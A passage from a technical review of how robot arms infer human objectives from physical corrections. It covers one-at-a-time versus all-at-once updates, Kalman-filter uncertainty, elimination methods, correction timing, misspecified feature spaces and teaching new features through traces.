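When only the weight on closeness was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule did better than the all-at-once rule at protecting the cup's orientation, which was already correct, but its final route was further from the right height (p < 0.001). The height result is surprising because the task fits the one-at-a-time rule's assumption that only one feature needs to change. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching becomes more complex. The second row of the table suggests another possible reason. When a push lowers the cup but tilts it more, the robot learns about height only under the all-at-once rule.

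The rules did not differ significantly in how long people pushed or how much force they used. The regret of the motion the arm carried out was also similar overall. So the reduction in effort seen in the simulation did not appear with people, even though the robot's estimates improved. One difference is that the experimenters told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked. Participants could have adapted their pushes to the rule, and knowing it may also have influenced their survey answers.

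### The cost of undoing

Participants answered survey questions about undoing, including whether they had to reteach the robot something it had known at the start. They reported significantly less undoing with the one-at-a-time rule (p < 0.01) and thought it updated the robot's objective more accurately (p = 0.031). They did not find its mistakes easier to reverse or feel more successful at teaching the task.

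Accidental changes are hard to undo partly because the push that reverses one can cause another. In the first example, the all-at-once robot ended with weights of 0.4 on closeness and −0.1 on uprightness. Suppose the person now twists the cup upright and lifts the hand slightly, for a feature difference of −0.1 in closeness and +0.3 in uprightness. The weights become 0.3 and 0.2. The weight on uprightness is back where it started, but the weight on closeness to the table has lost a quarter of what it gained from the first push.

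In the study's task with two wrong weights, the all-at-once robot's weights became less aligned with the true ones partway through, and participants then had to realign them. Mehta and colleagues describe a worse case, in which someone pushes too hard and the robot alternates between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it without settling. They also saw some people give up after a few corrections when teaching a one-at-a-time robot. Correction time can therefore be misleading, since a person who gives up spends little time correcting.

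The update rule treats a push that undoes an earlier one as new, independent evidence about what the person wants. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, instead interpret the corrections together. Their model assumes that people trade off improving the robot's immediate behaviour against its long-term performance, so a push that looks odd alone can make sense as part of a series. In their remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objectives best when the robot learned from the whole sequence. The robot can learn this way during the task, whereas a method that uses only the final corrected trajectory has to wait until the end.

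### Other ways to separate intention from accident

A push alone does not show which of its effects the person intended, so later methods add assumptions or require more input from the person.

Mehta and colleagues use assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they make mistakes. Before anyone touches the robot, the software simulates people with different preferences and noisy pushes. It then trains a neural network to add a correction to the original update, so that as many of these pushes as possible satisfy the condition given earlier. For example, if the designer expects people either to want the robot to avoid a laptop or not to care about it, the network moves the update from an unclear push towards one of those two preferences.

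Twelve people tested this method on a Franka arm that carried a cup past a pitcher. They spent less time correcting it than they did correcting a robot that learned one thing at a time, and the learned behaviour had lower regret. The designer's expectations included the right answers for two of the three tasks. In a simulation with an arm, the advantage disappeared when these expectations were wrong. The training for the user study also assumed that people's errors had no consistent bias. Mehta and colleagues limit the size of the network's correction because a stronger one could prevent people from teaching a preference the designer hadn't expected.

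Abi Nader and colleagues ask the person to speak while correcting the robot. One language model decides which features the words refer to. Another suggests how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident it is. The update for feature i is then

$$\hat{\theta}_i \leftarrow \hat{\theta}_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident, which gives its suggestion more influence than the push. The precision Λ is large for features the person didn't mention, so their weights barely change. Suppose someone says "keep it lower" during a push that changes closeness by +0.4 and uprightness by −0.3. If Λ = 1, σ² = 1 and μ = 0.5 for closeness, its weight rises by 0.45. If Λ = 100, σ² = 10 and μ = 0 for uprightness, its weight falls by only 0.003.

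The experiments suggest that identifying the right feature sometimes helps only a little. On a simulated arm, the error in the learned weights was 0.1018 with corrections alone and 0.1000 when the language model only selected the features. It fell to 0.0444 when the model also suggested the size of the change. Selecting features helped much more in a driving simulation with a cone and a puddle, where it reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.30. The full method reduced it to 0.08.

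Simulated people speak more clearly than real ones. Real people said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any of the features. With fifteen non-expert drivers, the error was 0.58 with corrections alone and 0.46 with the full method. An update based only on the language model's suggestion had an error of 0.57, even though the model also received the feature difference. The drivers used a steering wheel, and twelve experts in a pilot study moved a Franka arm with a hand controller. Neither study tested pushes on an arm. Recording and interpreting the words took roughly three to six seconds, which is long for a 15-second motion. The method also assumes that the language model's suggestions are unbiased and its confidence is realistic.

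*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes another use of language, in which a model adds, broadens or removes features before the robot learns their weights from demonstrations. Removing a feature would keep the robot from learning from accidental changes to it, but would not suit the coffee example, because the tilt matters to the task even though it was irrelevant to what the person meant by the push.

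Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's movement fixed and have the person rearrange virtual objects in extended reality until the movement is acceptable. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could distinguish the two objects using corrections to the robot, but one could after the researchers moved the laptop in the scene. The method works for preferences about objects, but it cannot separate height from tilt, because both describe the robot's own motion. The researchers also made the edits themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would make such clean edits.

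A robot can also infer less from the push. Wang and Fitzgerald treat a correction only as a preference for the new path. The new path can then be better overall even if the push accidentally tilted the cup, but a single comparison doesn't show whether the lower height or the tilt made it better. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) classifies a brief push as one of five instructions: guide the arm, give way, slow down, stop or switch to another target. Its classifier averaged an F1 score of 0.904 across the five, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The system adjusts the robot's motion instead of learning an objective, so an accidental tilt can't change a weight. However, it assumes a single point of contact, and the person can express only those five instructions.

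Finally, the robot can ask for more information. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method for full demonstrations. It finds features whose values vary widely from one demonstration to the next. Wide variation may mean that the person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. Given a list of candidate features, this recovered people's objectives better than asking at random. Checking for variation could also catch random accidents in pushes, since a tilt that differs every time would look unintended. But if someone always pulls the arm towards their chair, that feature changes consistently, so the robot would mistake the habit for a preference.

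## What a few corrections leave undetermined

Even a well-aimed push reveals little about a person's objective as a whole. If the person prefers the intended route to the planned one, all that follows is that the intended route scores higher under their true weights:

$$\theta \cdot \Delta\Phi > 0$$

With two features, the possible directions of θ form a circle. Only the direction matters, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which route scores highest. The push from the previous section, which lowered a cup and accidentally tilted it, had a feature difference of (0.4, −0.3) for closeness to the table and uprightness. It gives the inequality 0.4θ₁ − 0.3θ₂ > 0, which rules out half of the circle. If the person then lowers and straightens the cup, for a difference of (0.3, 0.3), a wedge of about 98 degrees remains, or 27% of all directions.

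That wedge still includes people with very different preferences, from someone who wants the cup tilted as much as they want it low to someone who cares more about keeping it upright than keeping it low. Starting from weights of 0 and 0.2, the basic update would give 0.7 and 0.2 after these two pushes. These happen to be close to the true weights in the example, 0.5 and 0.2, but the robot would have computed the same numbers for anyone in the wedge who pushed the same way.

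The inequality can hold even when part of a push is accidental. Under the true weights, the accidental tilt loses 0.06 and the lower height gains 0.20, so the push is still an improvement and the true weights stay inside the wedge.

Repeating the first push rules out nothing new, but a second push whose feature difference is perpendicular to the first's rules out half of the remaining directions. With more features, the remaining directions can differ widely even when they are a tiny share of the total. Ten perpendicular corrections to an objective with ten features leave only 1/1,024 of all directions, but two of the remaining directions can still be almost 90 degrees apart.

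### Learning by elimination

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) presents a method based on this kind of elimination. The robot starts with a box of possible weights, and each correction cuts part of it away. The method ignores a correction's size and requires only that it point in a direction that would improve the motion. This makes teaching easier near the end, when even a push in the right direction can go too far.

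Every cut passes through the robot's current guess, because the plan is the best one under that guess and a small change in any direction gains nothing. The true weights lie on the side of the cut where the person's correction is an improvement. The software then places its next guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. With r unknown weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, whichever helpful direction the person chooses.

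For a simulated pendulum with four weights, the guarantee allowed for up to 55 corrections before the set was small enough. People needed far fewer to get good motion. Seventeen volunteers pressed keys to teach a simulated arm to reach around an obstacle, and successful rounds took 3.7 corrections on average, compared with 11.2 under the older update rule. The older rule needs a size for each correction, which the software took from how long the person held the key. Hold time is a poor substitute for feeling an arm push back, so the newer rule's advantage may be smaller on a real arm.

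The simulated arm's objective had five weights, so the guarantee allows 41% of the original volume to remain after four corrections. A robot's motion can become correct long before its weights do. In the pendulum simulation, with corrections of moderate size, the older rule settled on wrong weights even though its regret and its distance from the ideal trajectory fell to zero.

Elimination can also permanently remove the true weights if a correction points the wrong way. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before each cut. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) applies the same idea to controllers with safety constraints, and its method can detect when learning has failed because the initial set did not contain the right weights.

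### Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know

A gentler approach makes some weights less probable without excluding them. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) describe a person who pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop near a table. The basic update teaches the arm to avoid both the laptop and the table, although the person may not mind the table. Losey and O'Malley want the robot to be confident that it should avoid the laptop and unsure about the table.

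Their method is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Besides the estimate θ̂, it stores a covariance matrix P. The diagonal of P holds the variance of each weight, which is large when the robot knows little about it. After a correction, the filter computes

$$\hat{\theta} \leftarrow \hat{\theta} + K\,\Delta\Phi$$

$$K = (P+M)H^{\top}\left[H(P+M)H^{\top}+N\right]^{-1}$$

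$$P \leftarrow (I-KH)(P+M)$$

The gain matrix K replaces the learning rate α in the basic update, which is otherwise unchanged. H describes how the features of the best route change when the weights change, so its columns are the J_i from the one-at-a-time method. N is the noise in people's corrections, M allows for preferences that drift over time, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the weights for the table and the laptop both start with a variance of 1, N is 0.25 for each feature and M is zero. The planned route passes close to the table but stays far from the laptop, so H is 0.5 for the table and only 0.1 for the laptop. Over three corrections, the gain for the table falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.5, and its variance ends at 0.25, while the laptop's variance is still 0.89. With a single learning rate, the robot would apply the same rate to both weights and keep no record of which one it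 had learned.

The filter needs a stronger assumption than θ·ΔΦ > 0, namely that the corrected route is a noisy version of the best possible route. If someone moves the cup halfway and settles for that, the filter infers that they wanted it halfway. The formula for P also doesn't contain the correction itself, so two contradictory corrections can produce about as much confidence in the estimate as two that agree.

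The same property lets the software calculate in advance how much it would learn from a correction in a given situation. Losey and O'Malley use this to choose the robot's starting position, or the layout of a virtual scene, that will make P smallest after the next correction. The best situations are those where a small change in the weights would change the route a lot. When the estimates for the laptop and the table were equally uncertain, the software started the arm between them, and when the estimate for the table was less certain, it started the arm nearer the table. This method partly makes up for the fact that the planner described earlier never acts to gather information, but only between tasks.

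*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons, where a person says which of two trajectories they prefer. In its kitchen test, the robot's initial objective left out one consideration, such as the cat, the stove or where a knife pointed. The paper reports that after ten targeted questions, the best trajectories kept a real arm away from the cat and the stove and kept the knife pointed away from the cat. Few of the stored trajectories avoided both the cat and the stove, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two.

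The covariance is also useful once nobody is there to correct the robot. The software makes a list of candidate weights, consisting of the estimate and versions of it shifted up and down by one standard deviation. A cautious robot should choose the route whose worst score across the list is highest:

$$\xi = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{\gamma}\; \gamma \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here γ runs over the candidates. This search is too hard for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley reverse the order. Their robot finds the best route for each candidate, picks the candidate whose best route scores lowest, and follows that route. In their simulations, this made a robot that was unsure about the table keep away from it.

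This works only if having less of a feature is the safe choice. Suppose the feature is the cup's uprightness, from 0 to 1, and its weight is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The candidate weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The worst case is −0.3, which favors a tilted cup, so the cautious robot would spill the coffee. If the designer had measured tilt instead of uprightness, the same calculation would keep the cup level.

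### The filter in simulation

Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on a simulated arm that carried coffee through 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the starting position. They compared the basic update, the filter with random arrangements, and the filter with arrangements it selected. The simulated person moved only one waypoint at a time, the one furthest from where they wanted it, which violates the filter's assumption about noise.

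Both versions of the filter reduced the error in the weights and the regret faster than the basic update did. Choosing the arrangements helped most in a second test, where the robot started with a nearly correct weight for one feature and no information about the other. The filter's starting variance was 0.01 for the known weight and 1 for the unknown one, so the designers had already correctly specified which weight it still needed to learn.

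Each simulated correction moved a waypoint towards the right place, so the corrections were biased only in being local and incomplete. The simulation therefore doesn't show how the filter would handle someone who always pulls the arm towards their chair. This error would be worse for a filter than for the basic update, because the filter's estimated uncertainty would shrink as the error accumulated.

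### When one push counts as twenty

The basic update treats each time step of contact as independent evidence. In Song and colleagues' recordings, contacts lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds, so software that updates ten times a second would run the rule about 5 times for the shortest push and 20 times for the longest. If each step had the same feature difference, the longest push would change the weights about four times as much, even if the person meant the same thing and moved more slowly.

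Updating repeatedly during one push is partly reasonable, because the robot replans after each update, and if the person is still pushing, the new plan is probably still wrong. But the person's errors carry over from one step to the next. Someone with an awkward grip tilts the cup for the whole push, and the software counts the same accident as new evidence at every update. This double counting would distort an estimate of uncertainty even more. In the earlier example, running the filter twenty times during one push would reduce the table's variance from 1 to about 0.05, as if twenty separate corrections had agreed. Losey and O'Malley avoid this by updating once for each corrected trajectory.

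Song and colleagues have a simple remedy for path-bending. When their software infers that a person wants to guide the arm, it estimates the total displacement the person wants and applies only the change since its last estimate. Holding on for longer therefore doesn't bend the path further unless that estimate changes.

Separate pushes can also depend on each other. Li and colleagues give the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person can correct only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. If the robot interprets the first push alone, it concludes that the person doesn't mind a squashed bag.

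Their method scores the whole sequence of K corrections under each possible set of weights:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta^{K-i} R(\xi_h^i;\theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_h^i \rVert^2$$

In this formula, ξ_h^i is the route after the i-th correction, β reduces the influence of earlier routes, and γ is the cost of effort. The software then compares this score with D*(θ), the best score that a person with those weights could have achieved with the same number of corrections:

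$$P(\xi_h^1,\dots,\xi_h^K \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta)-D^*(\theta)}$$

A set of weights becomes improbable if someone who held them could have done much better with K pushes. For example, a person who didn't care about the bag would have had no reason to make the second push. Finding D* requires searching over the timing and force of every push. This is slow, so the software does it beforehand for a limited set of candidate weights.

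Nine people tested the method on two Franka arms. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates, and it succeeded 82% of the time when it interpreted the sequence of corrections jointly. When it treated the corrections as independent, it succeeded 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. Under that assumption, the right objective sometimes started out as the most probable but became less probable as more pushes arrived.

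Using only the final trajectory gave 53%. In an online study with fifteen people, this simpler method did about as well as the joint one when people steered one robot, but much worse when they steered two. The benefit of joint interpretation seems to come from tasks that people can't fix with one push. Choosing among three candidates is also easier than estimating weights that could take any value. The joint method still needs someone to define where one correction ends and the next begins.

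### What the timing of a correction adds

A person who lets the arm move for six seconds before grabbing it also reveals something by waiting. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, by Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, tests whether a robot can use the timing of a correction. In the study, 120 people each watched a Kinova arm place blocks in coloured holes 64 times, and could move the arm whenever they liked. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole. The study recorded 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

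The researchers trained a neural network to predict when someone would intervene, given the arm's motion and the goal. They then used it in reverse. For each possible goal, the software asks how likely the person would have been to step in at that moment if that were the goal. It combines the answer with the place where the person grasped the gripper and the direction in which they started to move it:

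$$P(g \mid t_c, c) \propto P(t_c \mid g)^{0.8}\, P(c \mid g)^{0.2}$$

Here g is a possible goal, t_c is the time of the intervention, and c is the start of the correction.

Combining timing with grasp and direction identified the goal better than either source alone for corrections in the first 90% of the planned motion. With the latest corrections included, the combination did worse than grasp and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had finished the correction, because people usually let go very close to the goal. Many people waited until the arm had nearly finished, which limits the practical value of timing. Only 876 of the corrections came early enough for Wang and Fitzgerald's follow-up study, which excluded the last tenth of the motion.

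The follow-up turns each correction into a set of comparisons. At 30 matched points, the corrected path should be better than the planned path it replaced. Before the intervention, each moment should be slightly worse than the one before, on the assumption that people step in after seeing things get worse. Each comparison gives only an ordering, like the inequality at the start of this section, but a single correction now supplies many of them.

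Wang and Fitzgerald measured the mismatch between the inferred and true goals with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. In their preliminary tests, comparing whole paths gave a divergence of 0.70, while comparing them point by point gave 0.07. The comparisons from before the intervention gave 0.16 but best predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of just under a second. The method averages the evidence from the comparisons instead of adding it up, so 30 comparisons from one push don't count as 30 pushes.

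The results held for people whose corrections were not in the training data. But the training used the true goals, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have. Neither study used its inferences to control a robot, and both inferred a location, which is a much smaller unknown than how someone weighs height against tilt.

### Using the context of a push

Song and colleagues get more information from a brief push by considering what was happening around it. Their system, TATIC, estimates the contact force from the torques in the arm's joints and tracks how that force changes over a short period. It then selects one of the five instructions described earlier. The researchers trained and tested TATIC on 500 recorded episodes, then tested it on another 250 from rearranged workspaces.

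Force and arm speed alone left much of the person's meaning undetermined. A system using only these recognized the instruction with an F1 score of 0.583. Adding information about the workspace raised the score to 0.712, and adding information about how the force lined up with possible targets raised it to 0.841. The full system, which also used the point of contact and whether the next step of the task was ambiguous, scored 0.904. It still often confused guiding the arm with asking it to give way, because people push sideways for both.

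The system describes forces relative to the arm's direction of motion, and it still recognized instructions when the workspace was rearranged. It scored 0.871 in the new layouts, compared with 0.614 for a version that used fixed room coordinates.

### What silence means

When someone stops correcting a robot, they may be satisfied, or they may think that another push isn't worth the effort. If a push takes effort e, a person who weighs the benefit against the effort will correct the robot only when the benefit, θ·ΔΦ, is greater than e. Suppose the true weight on closeness is 0.5 and e is 0.05. The person will then accept a cup whose closeness is up to 0.1 away from what they want. If they get tired and e rises to 0.2, they will accept a gap of 0.4, which is as large as the change made by the first push in this section. The robot can't tell these cases apart, because in both it observes only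 that the person didn't push.

Under the exponential model, what a robot should infer when a person does nothing depends on how much effort a correction takes. In the earlier example, the robot had a 10% belief that the person wanted the mug low, and the effort of a push subtracted half a unit of reward. If the person does nothing, the belief should fall to about 5%. If fatigue raises the subtraction to two units, the belief should fall only to about 7%, because a tired person would probably leave the mug alone whether or not they wanted it low. A robot that doesn't know about the fatigue will lower its belief too far.

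The basic update avoids this mistake because it changes nothing when nobody pushes. The Kalman filter could make it worse if the software counted an uncorrected run as a correction of size zero. The estimate would stay the same but the variance would shrink, so the robot would grow more confident as the person gave up. This problem doesn't arise in Losey and O'Malley's simulations because the person corrects the robot every time. The sequence method of Li and colleagues includes a penalty on effort, but uses it to explain the pushes people made, and its γ is fixed, so it doesn't rise as someone tires.

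Some methods for training policies treat the absence of an intervention as a sign of approval. This can be misleading, because the timing data show that many people let the arm nearly finish before they stepped in, and Wang and Fitzgerald note that the decision to intervene doesn't always match whether the robot is failing. The absence of an intervention is also weak evidence about anything the robot's route did not involve. For example, if the laptop was in another room, the person had no reason to object to how the arm moves near laptops.

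## When the person cares about something the robot cannot represent

Every method described so far estimates weights on a fixed list of features. If the list leaves out something the person cares about, no choice of weights gives an objective close to what the person wants. The robot's set of candidate objectives, called its objective space, is then misspecified.

Suppose the objective counts route length and closeness to the table but has no feature for the angle of the cup. The arm carries the cup tilted, and the person twists the arm's wrist to level it. The twist also lowers the hand a little, so closeness rises by 0.1. The software can measure this accidental change but not the change in angle that the person wanted. In the earlier problem of accidental changes, it could measure both. With α = 1, the basic update raises the weight on closeness by 0.1. The new plan doesn't keep the cup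 level either, so the person twists the wrist again and the weight rises again. After three attempts, the cup is still tilted and the weight is 0.3, which was enough to switch the arm to a lower route in the earlier worked example.

The basic update relies on people to stop pushing once they are satisfied. When the robot has no feature for what they care about, no update can satisfy them, so the wrong weight keeps growing until they give up. Learning about one feature at a time doesn't help, because the robot still chooses that feature from its existing list.

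### Why a belief over weights doesn't help

Keeping a probability for each possible set of weights is not necessarily safer than keeping a single estimate, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. Suppose there are two candidates, that the person wants the cup low or that they don't care about its height. Twisting the wrist is unlikely in either case, so the model gives this push a probability of 0.3% if they want the cup low and 0.1% if they don't care. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for both should assign a 75% probability to the person wanting the cup low after one such push, and 96% after three. The tiny probabilities are a sign that neither candidate explains the push well, but only their ratio affects the result. The Kalman filter has a similar flaw, because its variance shrinks after every correction, whatever the correction was.

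Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot also estimate whether any of its candidates explains the input. They do this with a number β, which they call situational confidence. Their paper writes the objective as a cost, where lower is better. With the signs reversed to give a reward, their model of a push is

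$$P(u_h \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{\beta\left(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2\right)}$$

People nearly always choose the push that scores best if β is large, but if β is zero, every push is equally likely and gives no information about the weights. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues treat it as another unknown.

In the example, suppose there are 100 possible pushes, so each has a probability of 1% when β is zero, which is higher than 0.3%. If the robot starts with equal belief in all three explanations, it should be 71% sure after one push that its features don't explain what the person is doing, and 97% sure after three. Its belief that the person wants the cup low would then be about 51%, almost where it started.

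Bobu and colleagues calculate this kind of joint belief for complete demonstrations, which the software can process afterwards. They consider 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The calculation is too slow to run during a push, so they use a shortcut for corrections.

### How efficiently a push changed the known features

The shortcut assumes that people decide which feature values they want and then look for a push that produces them. Many pushes could produce the same values, and the software searches for the one that takes the least effort, u*. If the person's actual push took far more effort than u*, some of that effort probably went into something the features don't measure.

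All the pushes that produce the same feature values have the same θ·Φ, so that term cancels and only the effort remains. Laplace's method, which also simplified the basic update, then gives

$$P(u_h \mid \beta) \approx C\,\beta^{k/2}\, e^{-\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of torques that make up a push, one for each joint, and C doesn't depend on β. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the most probable value of β:

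$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Suppose an arm has seven joints and λ = 1, and a person makes one of two pushes that are equally hard, with ‖u_h‖² = 10, and that may bring the cup equally close to the table. If they push almost straight down, the most efficient push might have ‖u*‖² = 9, which gives β̂ = 7/(2 × 1) = 3.5. If they mostly twist the wrist, a much gentler push could have lowered the hand just as far, so ‖u*‖² might be 2, which gives β̂ = 7/(2 × 8) ≈ 0.44.

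Whether 0.44 counts as low depends on the arm and on λ. Bobu and colleagues therefore collected pushes for which they already knew whether the robot's features explained them, and measured how often each value of β̂ occurred in either case. During a task, the software uses these frequencies to work out w, roughly the probability that its features explain the current push. It then scales the basic update:

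$$\hat{\theta} \leftarrow \hat{\theta} + \alpha\, w\, \Delta\Phi$$

With α = 1, a rise of 0.4 in closeness raises its weight by 0.36 if w = 0.9, but by only 0.04 if w = 0.1. If w is always 1, this is the basic update. The software has to find the new weights numerically because w also depends on them. It calculates β̂ separately for each feature, since people often change several at once.

### Tests with and without the right feature

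The calibration data came from a case study in which twelve people pushed a seven-joint JACO arm to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its angle. The arm followed a fixed plan and did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues recalculated β̂ for each push with different lists of features, so the same push could be explained by one list but not another.

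β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, because some people pushed more efficiently than others. Even the unexplained pushes changed the known features noticeably, so the basic update would have learned something from them.

In the user study, twelve participants taught the arm four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each error, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants did every task with both the basic and the scaled update, without knowing how either worked.

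When the robot lacked the feature, the scaled update led to lower regret (p = 0.001), which Bobu and colleagues measured here as the distance between the features of the arm's motion and those of the ideal motion, not as a difference in score. The robot's weights also wandered less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two updates did not differ significantly in regret (p = 0.9991) or wandering (p = 0.16).

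Participants reported less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046), but they did not report that the robot completed the task or understood them any better. This is unsurprising, since a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup level with either update.

The calibration pushes included corrections to both height and cup angle, so the researchers had already measured unexplained pushes for the errors in the user study. A robot in a new setting would need new calibration data, and Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to get it. One setting in their noise model must also be neither too high nor too low, because at either extreme w goes to 1 and the robot learns from every push.

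### When a known feature hides a missing one

β̂ measures efficiency, which is only a rough guide to whether a feature is missing. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes clumsily gets a low β̂, and the robot largely ignores a correction it could have used. Someone who cares about a missing feature may also happen to change a known feature efficiently. For example, if a person pulls the cup away from their body and this also moves it straight away from a laptop, β̂ will be high and the robot will learn to avoid the laptop.

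Bobu and colleagues found this second failure in their study of demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's features were motion efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, so none of its candidate objectives was right. The method worked from one starting position, where the robot's belief spread over all the weights and favored the lowest values of β.

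From another starting position, some people's routes also stayed well away from the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took a more direct route around themselves, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. When the researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, confidence was low again, but the robot's belief still leaned towards avoiding the laptop.

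A robot that has made this mistake may do exactly what the person wants while the laptop stays where it is. If someone moves the laptop to the far side of the table, the robot may avoid it by carrying hot coffee closer to the person. The correction fixed the robot's behaviour for one arrangement of the room but left the objective wrong.

More varied demonstrations make this mistake easier to catch, because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit all of them. A longer list of features can make it harder, because the robot is more likely to find a feature that fits any single demonstration, and it may take a missing feature for slight noise in the person's movements.

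The study also produced a false alarm when the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, even though the robot had a feature for this. The feature added up the distance from the table along the whole route, so the best route went down to the table immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as people normally would. A single demonstration of this kind didn't clearly identify the right weights, but all twelve together did. A low β can therefore mean that the robot has the right feature but the wrong model of how people act on it, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

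### Teaching the robot a new feature

Detecting a missing feature prevents a wrong update, but it doesn't supply the right one. The robot with the tilted cup won't change its weight on closeness, and it will keep tilting the cup. Bobu and colleagues suggest the robot could ignore the push, or stop and ask the person to clarify. Asking helps only if the robot can add the answer to its objective.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for feature traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. Feature traces are movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

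A trace contains a lot of information because every state in it should have a higher feature value than every later state. A trace of 31 states gives 465 such pairs. The software trains a neural network φ to put them in the right order, using the model

$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

This fixes the order of values within each trace but doesn't relate them to the values in other traces. The training therefore also encourages the network to give all traces the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end. The person can give other starting and ending values if a feature doesn't fit this pattern. Once the network is trained, the software adds the new feature to the objective with a weight of zero, then applies the usual update using the push that triggered the request.

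The number of traces a robot needs to learn a feature depends on the feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) found that four traces from an expert were enough to teach a JACO arm to represent its distance from a table or a laptop. A feature that penalized being above either of two objects, or passing between them, needed more traces, and ten taught the arm only the feature's general shape. They checked each feature at 10,000 points across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

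They also tested whether a taught feature improved behaviour where nobody had corrected the robot. They compared the method, using ten traces, with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward network on complete demonstrations, using ten demonstrations. The software then planned routes between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals. The routes planned with the taught feature scored better under the true objective (p = 0.0001). This is good evidence that the method repaired the objective, although the traces and corrections came from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked.

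Twelve people with technical backgrounds who had never used the method then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of moving a real one. On average, their features were worse than the experts', but much closer to the experts' features than to untrained networks. When the robot was missing only one feature, a reward that used the novices' version was still more accurate than one learned from expert demonstrations (p < 0.0001).

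The 2022 paper found no reliable advantage over the demonstrations when the robot started with no features and the novices had to teach all of them. The novices were at a disadvantage in this comparison because an expert gave the demonstrations on a real robot arm, but errors in several taught features can still add up. In both tests, an expert provided the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights.

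A taught feature can also be wrong in ways the person doesn't notice. The network's input included the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of the hand. When the researchers trained on positions and orientation together, the network learned coincidental relationships between them, much as trained policies can learn misleading cues. So they used only positions for some features and only orientation for others. Making that choice in someone's home would require knowing what kind of feature was missing.

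The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. A person who has just pushed the arm presumably knows what bothered them, but Bobu and colleagues point out that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Rules with a sharp boundary, such as never crossing a line, are also awkward to teach, because the person has to demonstrate a movement along which the feature gradually decreases.

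### Learning a reward without a list of features

Mehta and Losey avoid the incomplete list by training a neural network to score the robot's states directly, using demonstrations, corrections and preferences. For a correction, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\xi_c) - R(\xi_r)\big) \; - \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(\xi_c) - R(\tilde{\xi}_c)\big)\right]$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term is small when the corrected stretch of motion, ξ_c, scores higher than the stretch it replaced, ξ_r. This is the same comparison as θ·ΔΦ > 0, without the features. One comparison is very little data for a neural network, so the second term adds more. The software makes random, smooth variations of the corrected stretch, ξ̃_c, and trains the network to score each of them lower than the original.

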